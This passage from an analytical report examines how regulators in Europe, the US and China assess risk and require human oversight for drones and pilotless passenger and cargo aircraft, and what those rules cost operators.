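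Step 7 combines the two classes into an assurance level from I to VI, which determines how much the operator has to prove. The table uses the same drone throughout, 2.5 metres across with a top speed of 30 metres per second, and assumes an air risk class for each place.

| | Farmland | Suburb | City centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | Under 50 | Under 5,000 | Under 50,000 |
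| Ground risk class at the start | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| After one point each for shelter and a parachute | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Assumed air risk class | b | c | c |
| Assurance level | II | IV | IV |
| Assurance level without shelter or parachute | III | V | VI |

The suburb and the city centre have the same level because air risk class c requires at least level IV. Class d requires level VI, even over an empty desert. Flying over fewer people therefore does little to lower the required level when the airspace is busy.

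Step 8 covers containment, which means keeping a drone that has gone wrong from reaching the places around its approved area. The operator looks at the land within about three minutes' flight at top speed, or 5.4 kilometres for this drone. If a city with an average of 20,000 people per square kilometre lay just beyond the buffer, the drone would need medium containment over farmland, at level II, but only low containment at level IV. The level II requirement is stricter because the operator has proved less about the drone.

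In step 9, the assurance level determines how well the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, five of which are in this table.

| Objective | Level II | Level IV |
|---|---|---|
| A design that takes account of system safety and reliability | Usually no proof required | Medium |
| Automatic protection against the crew's errors | No proof required | Medium |
| Controls and displays that suit the crew | Low | Medium |
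| A trained crew | Low | Medium |
| Tested procedures | Medium | High |

At the low standard, the operator generally declares that it meets the objective, and the authority may ask for the evidence. The medium standard requires supporting evidence, typically from tests or earlier flights, and the high standard requires a competent third party to check that evidence. Even an excellent parachute counts as low if only the operator's declaration supports it.

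The authority may approve a drone to fly over farmland without seeing any evidence about the safety of its design. JARUS refers to further guidance for level II drones that have new or complex features and little operating experience. These probably include many drones with trained perception systems. In step 10, the operator compiles all its evidence for the authority.

### Where a person earns credit

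SORA gives the most direct credit for human intervention when someone is watching the ground or the airspace. If the crew observes the ground during the flight so that the drone can avoid people, the ground risk class falls by one. If the pilot can see the drone, or has an observer alongside to watch the airspace, the air risk class falls by one, though never to class a. Keeping the drone in sight can also substitute for detect-and-avoid equipment in every air risk class. SORA assumes that an observer can't spot other aircraft more than about 2 nautical miles away.

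Most of this credit disappears once the drone is far beyond visual line of sight. A remote supervisor earns no credit for having a stop button, but can still help to keep the crash rate down. Under SORA, a drone that strays from its route is still "in control" if the crew can bring it back without putting anyone in immediate danger. Several of the 17 objectives concern people, so the operator has to support its claims about the crew with training, procedures and suitable screens.

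An autonomous flight fits this scheme badly, since SORA defines being in control by what the remote crew can do. JARUS nevertheless states that the method is "designed to be applicable to all levels of automation". EASA left that statement out of its list of what the method covers. It may have considered the statement unnecessary, but a company seeking approval for an autonomous flight in Europe could not rely on JARUS's wording.

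### Population categories in the US proposal

The proposed Part 108 would apply similar reasoning with less calculation. The FAA would sort areas into five categories by population density, each with its own restrictions. According to Pillsbury, a company with a permit could fly only in the three least crowded categories and would need an operating certificate for the other two. Because certificates involve stricter checks, a company would have to prove more about its organisation before flying over a city.

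The FAA would take its population figures from LandScan USA, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory develops, according to Autonomy Global (2025). Using the same data for every company stops each one from choosing whichever data set makes its route look emptiest. The data can't show that a park is full on the afternoon of a concert, which is probably one reason for the separate ban on flying over large gatherings.

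Any system of area categories also has to handle routes that cross more than one category. Suppose a drone flies 9.5 kilometres over farmland with 5 people per square kilometre and half a kilometre over a village with 4,000 people per square kilometre. The average density along the route is about 205. With the crash rate and other values used earlier, that average gives 0.06 deaths per million flight hours, well within SORA's target. The village's density alone gives 1.2 deaths per million hours, which exceeds the target.

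SORA uses the population density of the most crowded part of the area, so this flight would count as suburban. Cernan, Denele and Markert, in *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, call version 2.5 "a huge improvement" but want one more fix to how it treats population density. The average density gives a better estimate of total deaths, because the drone spends 95% of its journey over fields. But the empty fields don't reduce the risk to a villager when the drone is overhead, and a company with hundreds of daily flights over the same village would expose the same people each time. The highest density is also simpler to check. A fair compromise might be to use the average for the whole route and set a separate limit on flights over any one neighbourhood.

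### Flying close to structures

Flying a drone close to a bridge or power line mainly reduces the risk of hitting another aircraft. Part 108 would ease the rules for "shielded" inspection flights next to buildings and infrastructure, according to Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance*.

Britain's CAA published a similar policy in 2024 for what it calls an atypical air environment. This covers airspace within 100 feet of a building or other structure, within 50 feet of a long structure such as a railway or power line, and up to 50 feet above private property. Crewed aircraft must normally stay at least 500 feet from structures, so few should be in this airspace.

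In SORA, an atypical environment is in air risk class a, where a drone needs no detect-and-avoid equipment. The operator still has to assess the risk to people below, and the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* provides a British version of SORA 2.5 as one way to do it. For the 2.5-metre drone over the suburb, a change from air risk class c to class a would lower the assurance level from IV to III. The same change would not lower the level over the city centre, because the ground risk there alone requires level IV.

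Crewed aircraft sometimes fly next to structures. Helicopters inspect power lines, air ambulances land beside railways, and crop sprayers work around farm buildings and wires. The National Agricultural Aviation Association objected to Part 108 on behalf of these low-flying pilots. A drone operator can ask a power line's owner when the next helicopter inspection is due, but can't know in advance when an air ambulance will arrive. The drone should therefore at least detect aircraft that broadcast their position, even where the rules don't require it.

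A crash beside a structure can also cause damage that the formula leaves out. A drone that falls on a transformer might cut off a hospital's electricity without hitting anyone. JARUS excludes damage to critical infrastructure from SORA and recommends assessing it separately with the organisation responsible for the site.

### The Skyways flight over the Gulf

Flying offshore can reduce both risks. On 9 November 2026, the FAA authorised the Texas drone company Skyways to fly from Gibson, Louisiana, to a Shell platform in the Gulf of Mexico. According to *FAA Approves Long-Range Drone Flight to Offshore Oil Platform* (Ryan, 2026), the drone is to inspect a pipeline route on the way and simulate delivering equipment. The FAA did not announce the flight's date or distance.

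AIN's *FAA Grants First High-seas BVLOS Waiver to Skyways* (2026) presents the approval as the first of its kind on the high seas. Ryan reports that the FAA describes it more narrowly, as its first authorisation for a BVLOS flight that starts on the US coast and continues over the Gulf. Shell already had a waiver for drones launched from its offshore facilities, and had completed 44 flights from its Mars platform in April. *Shell Advances Drone Operations in the US Gulf* (Pallanich, 2026) reports that Shell was the first operator in the region that the FAA allowed to approve its own offshore BVLOS flights.

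Skyways used a waiver process that Congress created in 2024 as a faster alternative to exemptions. The applicant must show either that the flight will not adversely affect safety or that its precautions provide an equivalent level of safety. Both are much easier to show over an empty sea. EconoTimes' *FAA Authorizes Skyways Drone Flight From Louisiana to Gulf Platform* (2026) reports the company's claim that its drones have flown about 90,000 kilometres in 3,500 autonomous flights. At an assumed average speed of 100 kilometres per hour, that is 900 hours. Even with no crashes, that record could only support a claim of less than one crash per 300 hours.

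A crash rate of about one per 300 flight hours would be far too high over a suburb but low enough over water with one person per 10 square kilometres. Even if each crash killed everyone within an area of 100 square metres, the expected toll over that water would be about one death per 30 million flight hours.

The two ends of the route need more care. The flight starts on land, and the FAA's general guidance on high-seas flights applies only more than 12 nautical miles from the US, although EconoTimes points out that this guidance does not set the conditions for the Skyways flight. At the other end, a platform 100 metres square with 150 workers would have 15,000 people per square kilometre, as many as a city centre. SORA would exclude these workers from its target if they had agreed to take part and accepted the risk, although a crash would be just as dangerous to them.

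The sea can also make the drone's decisions worse. "With vision-based systems, glare is a huge issue," a Shell robotics engineer told the Journal of Petroleum Technology, as quoted by Ryan. A camera system that works well over fields might miss a crane on the platform when sunlight reflects off the waves.

### Moving from empty areas to crowded ones

The FAA describes its approach to drones as "phased" and "incremental" in *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. A pilot programme tested drone flights from 2017 to 2020. Its successor, BEYOND, has since worked with companies and with state, local and tribal governments on flights beyond visual line of sight. On 27 August 2026, the FAA announced a second phase of BEYOND with up to eight new participants, according to AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 To Expand Drone Integration* (2026).

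Programmes like this let companies collect evidence where a crash would do little harm. Some of that evidence applies elsewhere, since a motor probably wears out at a similar rate over a farm and a town. But a drone that has flown 10,000 hours over the sea may never have had to recognise a child in a garden. JARUS also takes the view that operators can't automatically count data from the open category towards approval for riskier flights. Before letting a company fly in a new area, a regulator should ask which of the drone's decisions the earlier flights tested.

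### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones flew into the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one shortly after the other. The crashes caused no serious injuries, and US authorities opened investigations. Amazon said it had found no fault in the drones or their supporting technology, but it added visual inspections of the landscape to look for moving obstructions such as cranes.

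Regulators should count crashes and near misses rather than wait for deaths. With the values used for the suburb, each crash causes an average of 0.015 deaths, so a company could expect about 67 crashes for every person killed. A regulator that waited would notice an unacceptable crash rate far too late.

The collisions also show a weakness in estimating crash rates from past flights. A drone whose software plans around known buildings can fly safely for months, then hit a newly built crane. If Amazon was right that its drones did not malfunction, more reliable components would not have prevented the crashes. The drones needed an up-to-date map or a sensor that could reliably detect the crane. A population limit would have reduced the danger to people below, but not the chance of hitting the crane.

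Human oversight might have prevented the second crash more easily than the first. When a drone stops reporting its position, a supervisor or a simple automatic rule can hold back every other drone on that route, even before anyone knows what went wrong. SORA's points system gives no specific credit for this precaution, although an operator could include it in its procedures.

### When the whole fleet has the same fault

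A software fault can affect many drones at once. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other at its test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to records from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, a software update had made the drones' laser height sensors more prone to false readings in rain. Their software wrongly registered a landing and cut the motors about 200 feet above the ground. Amazon paused drone deliveries to customers the next month while it changed the software.

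Limiting the flights to a test range kept the drones from falling on a town. If rain set off the same fault in 100 of a company's drones over a suburb, the expected number of deaths, using the earlier values, would be 1.5 within a few minutes. Over farmland with 50 people per square kilometre, it would be 0.015.

SORA's target does not distinguish between 100 drones falling at once and 100 separate crashes. If the fleet flew around the clock and all 100 drones fell together once every 15,000 hours, or about every 20 months, the average would be one death per million flight hours, right at the limit. The public would probably react very differently if 100 drones fell on one town in an afternoon than if the crashes were spread over 20 months. With separate crashes, the company might also find the fault after the first one.

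EASA and JARUS both recommend looking for shared causes of failure when many drones fly in relation to each other, as in light shows. Delivery drones on separate routes may not fit that description, but they usually run the same software. Authorities should ask any operator with a large fleet for this analysis, and should probably limit how many drones running the same untried update may fly over a crowded area at once.

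The company could first install an update on 20 drones that fly over farmland. If each flew for 10 hours a day, they would complete 1,000 hours in five days. In the Pendleton case, five dry days would have revealed nothing, so the company would also have to wait for rain.

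## How far have aircraft for passengers and large cargo got without a pilot on board?

Limiting where an aircraft flies protects people on the ground but not its passengers. China has certified a pilotless passenger aircraft, EHang's EH216-S, but in late August 2026 the company was still waiting for permission to sell tickets. The US has not certified one, though large cargo aircraft have flown there with nobody on board.

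### When nobody can sacrifice the aircraft

A delivery drone or large cargo aircraft in trouble can crash-land in an empty area if it can reach one. An air taxi that did this could kill its passengers, so it has to keep flying until it reaches a safe place to land.

The table uses the earlier values for a delivery drone. It is also based on the assumptions that a cargo aeroplane crash kills everyone in a 1,000-square-metre area and that an air taxi crash kills all four passengers.

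| Aircraft | Area below | Expected deaths per crash | Hours between crashes needed for one death per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drone | Farmland | 0.00015 | 150 |
| Delivery drone | Suburb | 0.015 | 15,000 |
| Cargo aeroplane | Farmland | 0.05 | 50,000 |
| Cargo aeroplane | Suburb | 5 | 5 million |
| Air taxi, counting only passengers | Anywhere | 4 | 4 million |

A cargo company can make its safety target 100 times easier to meet by flying over farmland instead of a suburb. Changing the route helps an air taxi company very little, because its passengers are at risk wherever the aircraft flies. Carrying cargo is therefore much easier to justify than carrying people, but only if the aircraft avoids crowded places.

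The engineering targets are also stricter. For air taxis that carry paying passengers over cities, EASA sets the same one-in-a-billion limit for each catastrophic failure as it does for large aeroplanes.

### EHang's EH216-S

The EH216-S is a two-seat electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically (an eVTOL). Its passengers have no flight controls. The aircraft follows a route that staff load before take-off, while people in a ground control centre monitor it over a data link. Because they can intervene, the flight is not autonomous under the European legal definition. It is unclear whether any of the aircraft's software was built with machine learning, but a preset route leaves few decisions to make in flight.

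The Civil Aviation Administration of China issued the type certificate in October 2023. EHang also holds a production certificate, which lets it build copies of the approved design, and the aircraft has a standard airworthiness certificate. In 2025 the authority gave Hey Airlines, a joint venture between EHang and the city of Hefei, an operating certificate for pilotless passenger flights, according to 闫's *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (2026). An EHang subsidiary in Guangzhou received one too.

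These certificates have not yet led to an ordinary air taxi service. By August 2026, the two operators had been running trial flights for about a year and a half, according to 吴's *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (2026), a Chinese news report on EHang's results. In Hefei, people can use an app to book a short flight from a centre in Luogang Park, but in July the centre still had no approval to sell tickets to the public. The flights are mainly for sightseeing rather than for travel across the city.

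EHang's chief executive, Hu Huazhi, told investors that a serious accident in June had delayed the Hefei approval. The accident involved a light sport aircraft with a pilot on board, not an EHang aircraft. 财新网's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026) reports that regulators became more cautious about all low-altitude flying after late June, which slowed approvals for other projects too.

A crash of a piloted aeroplane is almost no evidence of whether the EH216-S is safe. It may reveal more about rescue services and how well local authorities supervise low-altitude flights, which matter to both kinds of aircraft. EHang's chief financial officer also said the rules and supporting arrangements for commercial passenger flights were still incomplete, so the accident was probably not the only cause of the delay.

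An EHang executive told China.org.cn that the company had completed more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei. Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) puts the company's total at nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries, though many of these may have carried nobody.

If the average flight lasts ten minutes, 100,000 flights amount to about 16,700 hours. Flying that long without a crash would show with 95% confidence only that the aircraft crashes less than once in 5,600 hours. The table's target for an air taxi is hundreds of times stricter. As with airliners, the argument for the aircraft's safety has to come mostly from its design and from tests of its parts, which manufacturers rarely publish in full.

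EHang also hopes to obtain a commercial operating certificate in Thailand by the end of 2026, and has set up a working group with the Thai aviation authority and the government of Phuket, according to 证券时报's *亿航智能与泰国民航局、普吉府政府成立专项工作组 加速无人驾驶eVTOL商业落地*. Its "Fast Track" plan offers other countries the evidence behind its Chinese certificates, and EHang expects this to cut approval times from years to months. Sri Lanka was the first to join.

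Reusing this evidence makes sense because repeating every test would waste time. But a small aviation authority may have too few specialists to check the work, and would then depend heavily on China's judgement.

### The US pilot programme

In the US, the FAA's eVTOL Integration Pilot Program (eIPP), created by presidential order in June 2025, lets uncertified aircraft make some realistic flights. FLYING's *Elroy Air's Autonomous Chaparral Delivers Lunch on A-to-B Flight* describes it as a three-year programme in which the FAA eases restrictions on such aircraft to study how they perform in service.

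The U.S. government chose eight projects from more than 30 proposals in March 2026, and the FAA will use their data to develop new regulations, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *THE FUTURE OF AVIATION IS HERE* (2026). In these projects, state and local governments work with manufacturers and operators.

Many of the programme's flights have had pilots on board. By 1 December 2026, the FAA had not given a type certificate to any eVTOL, with or without a pilot, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026). Removing the pilot is therefore only one of the things that make these aircraft hard to certify, since their batteries, motors and unusual flight controls also need approval.

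### Wisk's air taxi

Wisk Aero's Generation 6 is a four-passenger electric air taxi that will have no pilot on board from its first commercial flight. Three other US manufacturers, Archer, Joby and Beta, plan to start with pilots and add autonomy later, according to Daleo's *Breaking New Ground*. The Generation 6 first flew in December 2025. On that flight it took off vertically, hovered and performed some stabilised manoeuvres, according to Australian Flying's *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2026).

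Every Wisk flight would have a "multi-vehicle supervisor" on the ground, who would oversee several aircraft, talk to air traffic control and be the pilot in command of each one, according to Wisk's *Your Questions, Answered*. The supervisor could send an aircraft to another landing site or order it to land immediately. The job resembles that of the flight coordinator in the FAA's drone proposal, but the supervisor would have a pilot's legal authority.

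A passenger who felt ill would press a call button and speak to a "hospitality manager", who Wisk says would direct the aircraft to continue or divert. But under US law, the pilot in command makes the final decision. Wisk would need a clear procedure for cases where the manager wants to land and the supervisor, who knows about the weather and traffic, does not want to.

Wisk says its data link is "not safety-critical", because an aircraft that lost contact would continue to its destination or an alternative site. But a failure that the aircraft could survive only with the supervisor's help would be fatal during an outage. Wisk's safety case therefore can't rely on the supervisor to deal with the most dangerous failures unless Wisk can show that the link will almost certainly be working.

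The aircraft uses no AI or machine learning. It has three flight computers that compare their outputs and vote, according to Wisk's *How Autonomous Flight Works*. Voting works well if one computer fails, but may not help with a programming mistake that all three share.

Wisk also says automation already performs about 93% of pilot functions on airliners. This is only partly reassuring, because the other 7% probably includes many of the emergencies that designers found hardest to automate, as Bainbridge's argument suggests.

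Wisk still needs type, production and operating certificates, and must satisfy the FAA about its ground station and supervisors. *NASA, Boeing's Wisk Aero Make Self-Flying Aircraft Breakthrough* (Daleo, 2026) describes fitting the aircraft into air traffic control as a major challenge. In a simulation with NASA, it reports, one supervisor managed three of the aircraft among ordinary traffic. Wisk has proposed new "Automated Flight Rules" but intends to operate under existing instrument flight rules.

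In October 2026 the FAA published draft design standards for vertiports, the small airports that air taxis would use. AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026) reports that the draft postpones guidance on aircraft without a pilot on board until the agency has done more research. Wisk has built a test vertiport in Hollister, California, where it plans to test landings without GPS and in very poor visibility. Plans for the site run until early 2028.

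Archer is buying Wisk from Boeing and expects to complete the deal by the end of 2026. AIN's *Archer To Acquire Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid from Boeing* (2026) gives 2030 as the expected date for Wisk's aircraft to enter service.

AIN also reports that a former software manager sued Wisk in June, alleging that it fired her for reporting that flight software had failed verification steps required under DO-178C. Wisk declined to comment on the pending case, and the allegation is unproven. It matters here because the main advantage of conventional software, easier approval, depends on engineers carrying out the required checks.

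### Reliable Robotics and the Cessna Caravan

Reliable Robotics adds automation to the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aeroplane that has carried passengers and freight since the 1980s, so it does not have to certify a new airframe. A pilot supervises the flight from the ground. The company presents its system as an extension of the autopilot rather than as AI.

The company flew a Caravan with nobody on board in November 2023. Its more recent flights at Albuquerque International Sunport, under the eIPP, had a remote pilot in Mountain View, California, and a safety pilot on board. AIN called the aircraft "automated", and it did not meet the European definition of autonomous.

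The Caravan already has a type certificate, but Reliable Robotics needs a supplemental type certificate, the FAA's approval for a major change to a certified design, for the new system. The company must show that the system can handle take-off, landing and a lost link, and that the aircraft can avoid others without a pilot on board to see them. An operator would then need approval to carry cargo this way.

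Joby has tested another automated Caravan, which it acquired when it bought the company Xwing. The aircraft flew 3,199 miles from California to North Carolina, and its safety pilot made no control inputs, according to AirPro News' *Joby Aviation Completes First Autonomous US Transcontinental Flight* (2026). A ground operator monitored the journey.

The journey is good evidence that the system can handle ordinary flights across a large country, but weak evidence about emergencies, because the safety pilot never had to act and so probably did not see one. At an assumed 180 miles per hour, the journey would have taken about 18 hours, less than a new airline pilot flies in a fortnight. The next useful test would be to introduce faults deliberately and record how often the safety pilot has to take over.

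### Elroy Air's cargo flights

In late August 2026, Elroy Air's Chaparral made the first flights under the eIPP with nobody on board, carrying medical supplies, spare parts, food and water at Houma-Terrebonne Airport in Louisiana. The Chaparral is a new hybrid-electric aircraft that takes off vertically. The company advertises a payload of more than 500 pounds and a maximum range of 450 miles.

Popa's *A pilotless cargo aircraft flew over Louisiana* (2026) reports that air traffic control handled the Chaparral alongside other aircraft and that its route took it over houses. This makes the flights more demanding than a test over an empty desert. But AIN's *Elroy Air Flies First Uncrewed Logistics Demonstrations under eIPP* (2026) reports that Elroy Air wouldn't say how many flights it had made, how far they went or whether they were beyond visual line of sight. A short flight within sight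 of its remote pilot would show much less about detect and avoid than a long one to an offshore platform.

Elroy Air called the Chaparral's flights autonomous, while the FAA (2026) called the aircraft "remotely piloted" and "highly automated". The FAA's wording implies that a remote pilot could intervene, but neither description specifies which commands the pilot could send. It is also unclear how much of the aircraft's software was produced by machine learning.

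Elroy Air argues that carrying cargo instead of people opens up "unique regulatory pathways", according to ASDNews' *Elroy Air Selected to Provide Autonomous Aerial Cargo Delivery* (2026). It is also seeking military airworthiness approval, which could let it gain experience with the armed forces before civil certification. For routine commercial flights, it would still need the FAA to approve the aircraft and the operation.

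### Chinese, US and European routes to approval

| | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of a pilotless passenger aircraft | EH216-S certified | Wisk's application pending | None certified |
| Permission to carry paying passengers | Operating certificates issued, but public ticket sales awaiting approval | Operating certificate needed after design approval | Air taxi operating rules cover only aircraft with a pilot on board |
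| Person responsible during flight | Staff of the certified operator on the ground | Wisk proposes a supervisor as pilot in command | Remote pilot licence required "where applicable" |
| Flights before full commercial approval | Trial passenger flights in two cities | Demonstrations under the eIPP | Individual authorisations for trials |

China has moved furthest by writing certification conditions for a single aircraft and starting with simple routes. EHang therefore knew which requirements it had to meet, but the delay in Hefei shows that a company can hold every aircraft and operator certificate and still lack permission to do business.

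The US is trying to fit new aircraft into its ordinary aviation system. The FAA says in *Advanced Air Mobility* that it has finished updating its rules so that powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and cruise on wings, can operate in US airspace. This helps piloted air taxis more than Wisk, which still needs an accepted way to supervise several aircraft. The proposed Part 108 wouldn't help Wisk, because it excludes passengers, or Reliable Robotics, because its Caravan weighs several times the proposed limit.

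Europe's certified category covers these aircraft, but their operating rules are not yet complete. EASA's first AI proposal covers AI only up to Level 2, though that limit wouldn't apply to an aircraft like Wisk's, which contains no AI. ICAO's new standards could help remotely piloted aircraft carry cargo between countries, but not yet passengers.

### What is delaying each project

| Project | Human oversight | Air traffic and detect and avoid | Aircraft certification |
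|---|---|---|---|
| EH216-S | Ground staff provide it | Preset local routes reduce the problem | Complete |
| Wisk | One person must be able to oversee several aircraft | Major challenge, especially near cities | Main obstacle for now |
| Reliable Robotics | A remote pilot provides it | Probably the main obstacle | Aeroplane approved, automation not |
| Elroy Air | A remote pilot provides it | Partly tested at Houma | Probably the main obstacle |

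EHang's main obstacle doesn't fit any of these columns, because it is waiting for the final commercial approval.

All four projects already have a person on the ground, so the requirement for human oversight is not the main obstacle to any of them. It could become one later. A company that wanted one person to supervise 20 air taxis would have to show what happens when a storm closes several landing sites at once, and a simulation with three aircraft is not enough to show that.

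### Fixed rules or learned decisions?

Wisk's *Autonomy, explained* describes the company's software as "logic-driven, procedural-based" and says it produces deterministic outcomes. A neural network can be just as deterministic if it stops learning before it enters service. The greater advantage of fixed rules is that engineers can trace each one to a requirement and test it.

An air taxi's flight-control software would need to meet Level A of DO-178C, and EASA will not initially accept learned components at that level. A company that uses fixed rules can follow a process that certifiers already know, and rely on a supervisor for broader decisions such as where to divert.

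Others think this is too cautious. Jon Hanlon, who oversees airworthiness at the drone delivery company Zipline, told NBAA, the US business aviation association, that fixed code developed with machine learning could be as safe as a human and would probably be safer. But Zipline's drones carry no people, so they can end a flight in ways that an air taxi can't.

Fixed rules limit what an aircraft can do. Wisk plans to fly predefined routes between prepared landing sites. If a damaged aircraft couldn't reach any of those sites, it would have to land somewhere nobody had checked. A trained camera system might then be better than written rules at telling an empty car park from a crowded one, even if it sometimes made mistakes.

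For an air taxi flying between a few vertiports, the limitation is probably worth accepting, because the company can choose routes with plenty of places to land. It is more serious for the Chaparral, which Elroy Air wants to send to disaster areas and other places without normal landing facilities. Cargo aircraft are also better suited to trying learned landing systems, provided they fly where few people live.

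Wisk's approach could change under its new owner. According to AIN, Archer plans to use software from Wisk and the other businesses it is buying to develop "Zee", its AI model for aerospace and defence. That doesn't mean Zee will fly the Generation 6, but if Archer gave Zee a safety-critical role, Wisk would lose much of the advantage it gained by avoiding machine learning.

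## How do these requirements affect commercial uptake?

Oversight requirements may make flights too expensive even for a company that can meet all of them. The company has to pay supervisors, produce evidence for approval, avoid routes the rules forbid, and wait for regulators to finish the rules. These burdens affect a delivery company with a hundred drones very differently than they affect an inspector who owns one.

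### What supervision adds to the price of a delivery

The labour cost is easy to estimate:

supervision cost per delivery = supervisor's cost per hour ÷ (aircraft supervised × deliveries per aircraft per hour).

The table assumes that a supervisor costs $60 an hour and that each drone makes four deliveries an hour.

| Aircraft per supervisor | Cost per delivery | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15.00 | Part 107's default limit |
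| 3 | $5.00 | About the most that pilots found comfortable in a NASA simulation |
| 5 | $3.00 | |
| 10 | $1.50 | |
| 20 | $0.75 | |
| 90 | $0.17 | The larger fleet in the simulator trial with Wing's pilots |

Most of the saving from assigning more aircraft to each supervisor comes from the first few. Increasing the number from one to five saves $12 a delivery, while increasing it from 20 to 90 saves only 58 cents. A regulator could therefore set a cautious limit on aircraft per supervisor without ruining a delivery business. A company that already had 20 aircraft per supervisor would save at most 75 cents a parcel by removing the supervisor, so it would have little commercial reason to make its fleet autonomous in the legal sense.

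The comparisons with NASA's and Wing's pilots come from simulators, not from FAA-approved ratios. But pilots at five US delivery companies could each oversee several drones by November 2024, and those companies were already paying less than $15 a delivery for supervision.

Demand can matter as much as the number of drones per supervisor, because supervisors are paid the same in a quiet hour. If one supervisor oversees 20 drones that each make only one delivery an hour, supervision costs $3 a parcel, the same as with five drones making four deliveries each.

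The formula applies poorly to inspection work. A pilot who spends two hours examining a bridge costs $120 at the same rate, but the customer is partly paying for the pilot's judgement about where to point the camera, so letting that pilot oversee 20 drones would not make the inspection 20 times cheaper.

### How many operators have approval

The figures in this table come from Daleo's *The Great Drone Debate* (2026), Furchtgott-Roth's comment on the proposed rule (2025), the FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026) and an article in Commercial UAV News.

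| US figure | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| People who have qualified as Part 107 remote pilots | Nearly 500,000 | June 2026 |
| Part 107 waivers for flying out of sight | 665 | 30 September 2025 |
| Drone operators with an air carrier certificate | 7 | 2025 |
| Agricultural drone operators | Over 2,000 | 2025 |
| Public safety drone programmes | Over 1,900 | 2026 |

These numbers count permissions and organisations, not flights. One company with a waiver might fly every day while another hardly flies, and seven delivery companies could make far more flights than 2,000 farm operators.

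AUVSI counted more than 657 active BVLOS waivers in 2025, 88% more than a year earlier. Part 107 required a certified pilot throughout that period, so the pilot requirement alone can't have been holding those additional operators back. The growth is probably due to easier approval. The FAA says it has improved the waiver process and begun using AI to handle applications with less labour, but it doesn't say how much of the growth this caused.

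The FAA has poor data for estimating how much the proposed rule would increase uptake. According to Commercial UAV News, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general criticised the agency in June 2025 because in January 2023 it had stopped collecting data on the economic and social benefits of drones. Any official estimate of the rule's benefits therefore has to rely on older data, outside studies or assumptions.

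In testimony to Congress, Ellman, a drone industry representative, estimated the savings from using drones in precision agriculture at about $700 million a year. But that figure is for the technology as a whole, and more than 2,000 agricultural operators already work under existing rules, so only part of the saving would depend on Part 108.

### Paying for approval

The proposed rule would add costs for equipment, data services, background checks, training and record-keeping. Commercial UAV News cites estimates that compliance could cost an operator tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars in one-time, per-aircraft and annual expenses. Operators with large fleets can spread the fixed costs over far more flights.

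Suppose compliance costs $100,000 per company plus $20,000 per drone over five years. A delivery company with 100 drones would pay $2.1 million. If each drone made four deliveries an hour for eight hours a day, 300 days a year, the fleet would complete 4.8 million deliveries over the five years, and compliance would add 44 cents to each. An inspector with one drone would pay $120,000. At 100 inspections a year, that would add $240 to each inspection.

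The inspector might also need a new drone. In its response to the proposal, *Comments BVLOS DOT Letter* (Crenshaw, 2025), the US Chamber of Commerce objects that a five-pound drone would have to meet the same design requirements as a 1,300-pound one. Those requirements would rule out any single point of failure in the power system and require the drone to stay under control if part of its propulsion failed. Most small inspection drones have four rotors and usually can't stay level after losing one. The Chamber believes no small drone on the market meets all the requirements.

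The FAA has a good reason to require a spare motor on a heavy drone that flies over houses. The same requirement is harder to justify for a five-pound drone that stays beside a power line, because it would hit a small area with much less energy if it fell. A standard that varied with weight and location would protect people on the ground at a lower cost.

Large companies have complaints too. Crenshaw warns that security checks could extend to shop and fast-food workers who only load parcels. A company that delivers from 100 restaurants with 20 such workers each would need 2,000 new checks a year if all of them were replaced within that time, though it might employ only a few dozen flight coordinators. Crenshaw suggests exempting people who don't know a parcel's destination or can't change the drone's route. That seems reasonable for risks that depend on the destination or route, but an exempt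 worker could still put something dangerous in the parcel.

### Losing part of the market

Restrictions on where drones can fly raise the cost of each delivery, even when a company can easily comply with them. The company pays for a delivery site's staff, charging equipment and rent however many customers the site can reach. If those costs come to $1,000 a day, 500 deliveries a day cost $2 each. If the rules exclude areas where 40% of the customers live, the remaining 300 deliveries cost $3.33 each. The extra $1.33 is more than the cost of supervision per delivery when one person supervises 20 drones.

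The proposed delivery permit would probably not have such a large effect in the suburbs. It would allow up to 100 drones of up to 55 pounds each to fly over suburban areas, according to Supply Chain Dive. The FAA expects permit holders to deliver mainly to housing developments and single-family homes. These customers also have the yards that a drone such as Amazon's MK30 needs. A company would need a certificate to serve dense city districts.

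Utility companies would have a bigger problem, because they can't move a substation out of a city. Crenshaw argues that population density is irrelevant when a drone inspects a site that the public can't enter. This is only partly right, because a drone that strays at 15 metres per second can cross 100 metres of fenced ground in about seven seconds and reach a busy street. The FAA could allow such inspections under a permit, rather than a full certificate, if the operator showed that the drone would stay inside the fence.

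*Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a related criticism of the proposed detection requirements, which depend partly on population density. Population density is a poor guide to how many aircraft fly over a place, so the rule could require drones to carry expensive sensors over a city district with almost no low-flying aircraft, but not over a farm where crop-spraying aircraft work.

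### The cost of waiting

The president had ordered a final rule by February 2026, according to Roberson, Inman and Yepez's *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (2025). Congress had set its own deadline in December, and the rule missed both. Ryan reported that Scott Shtofman of AUVSI said operators "have built their plans around" Congress's timeline.

A start-up that spends $300,000 a month needs to raise another $3.6 million for each year of delay. A company such as Amazon can cover its costs during a delay with money from its other businesses. Long delays can therefore reduce competition even if the final rule treats every company equally.

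The FAA expects parcel deliveries to move from its air carrier rules to Part 108 only after it has issued the final rule and completed the necessary preparations. It estimates that deliveries under Part 108 could start one to two years after the rule is issued. If it published the rule in January 2027, the first deliveries under Part 108 might take place in 2028 or early 2029.

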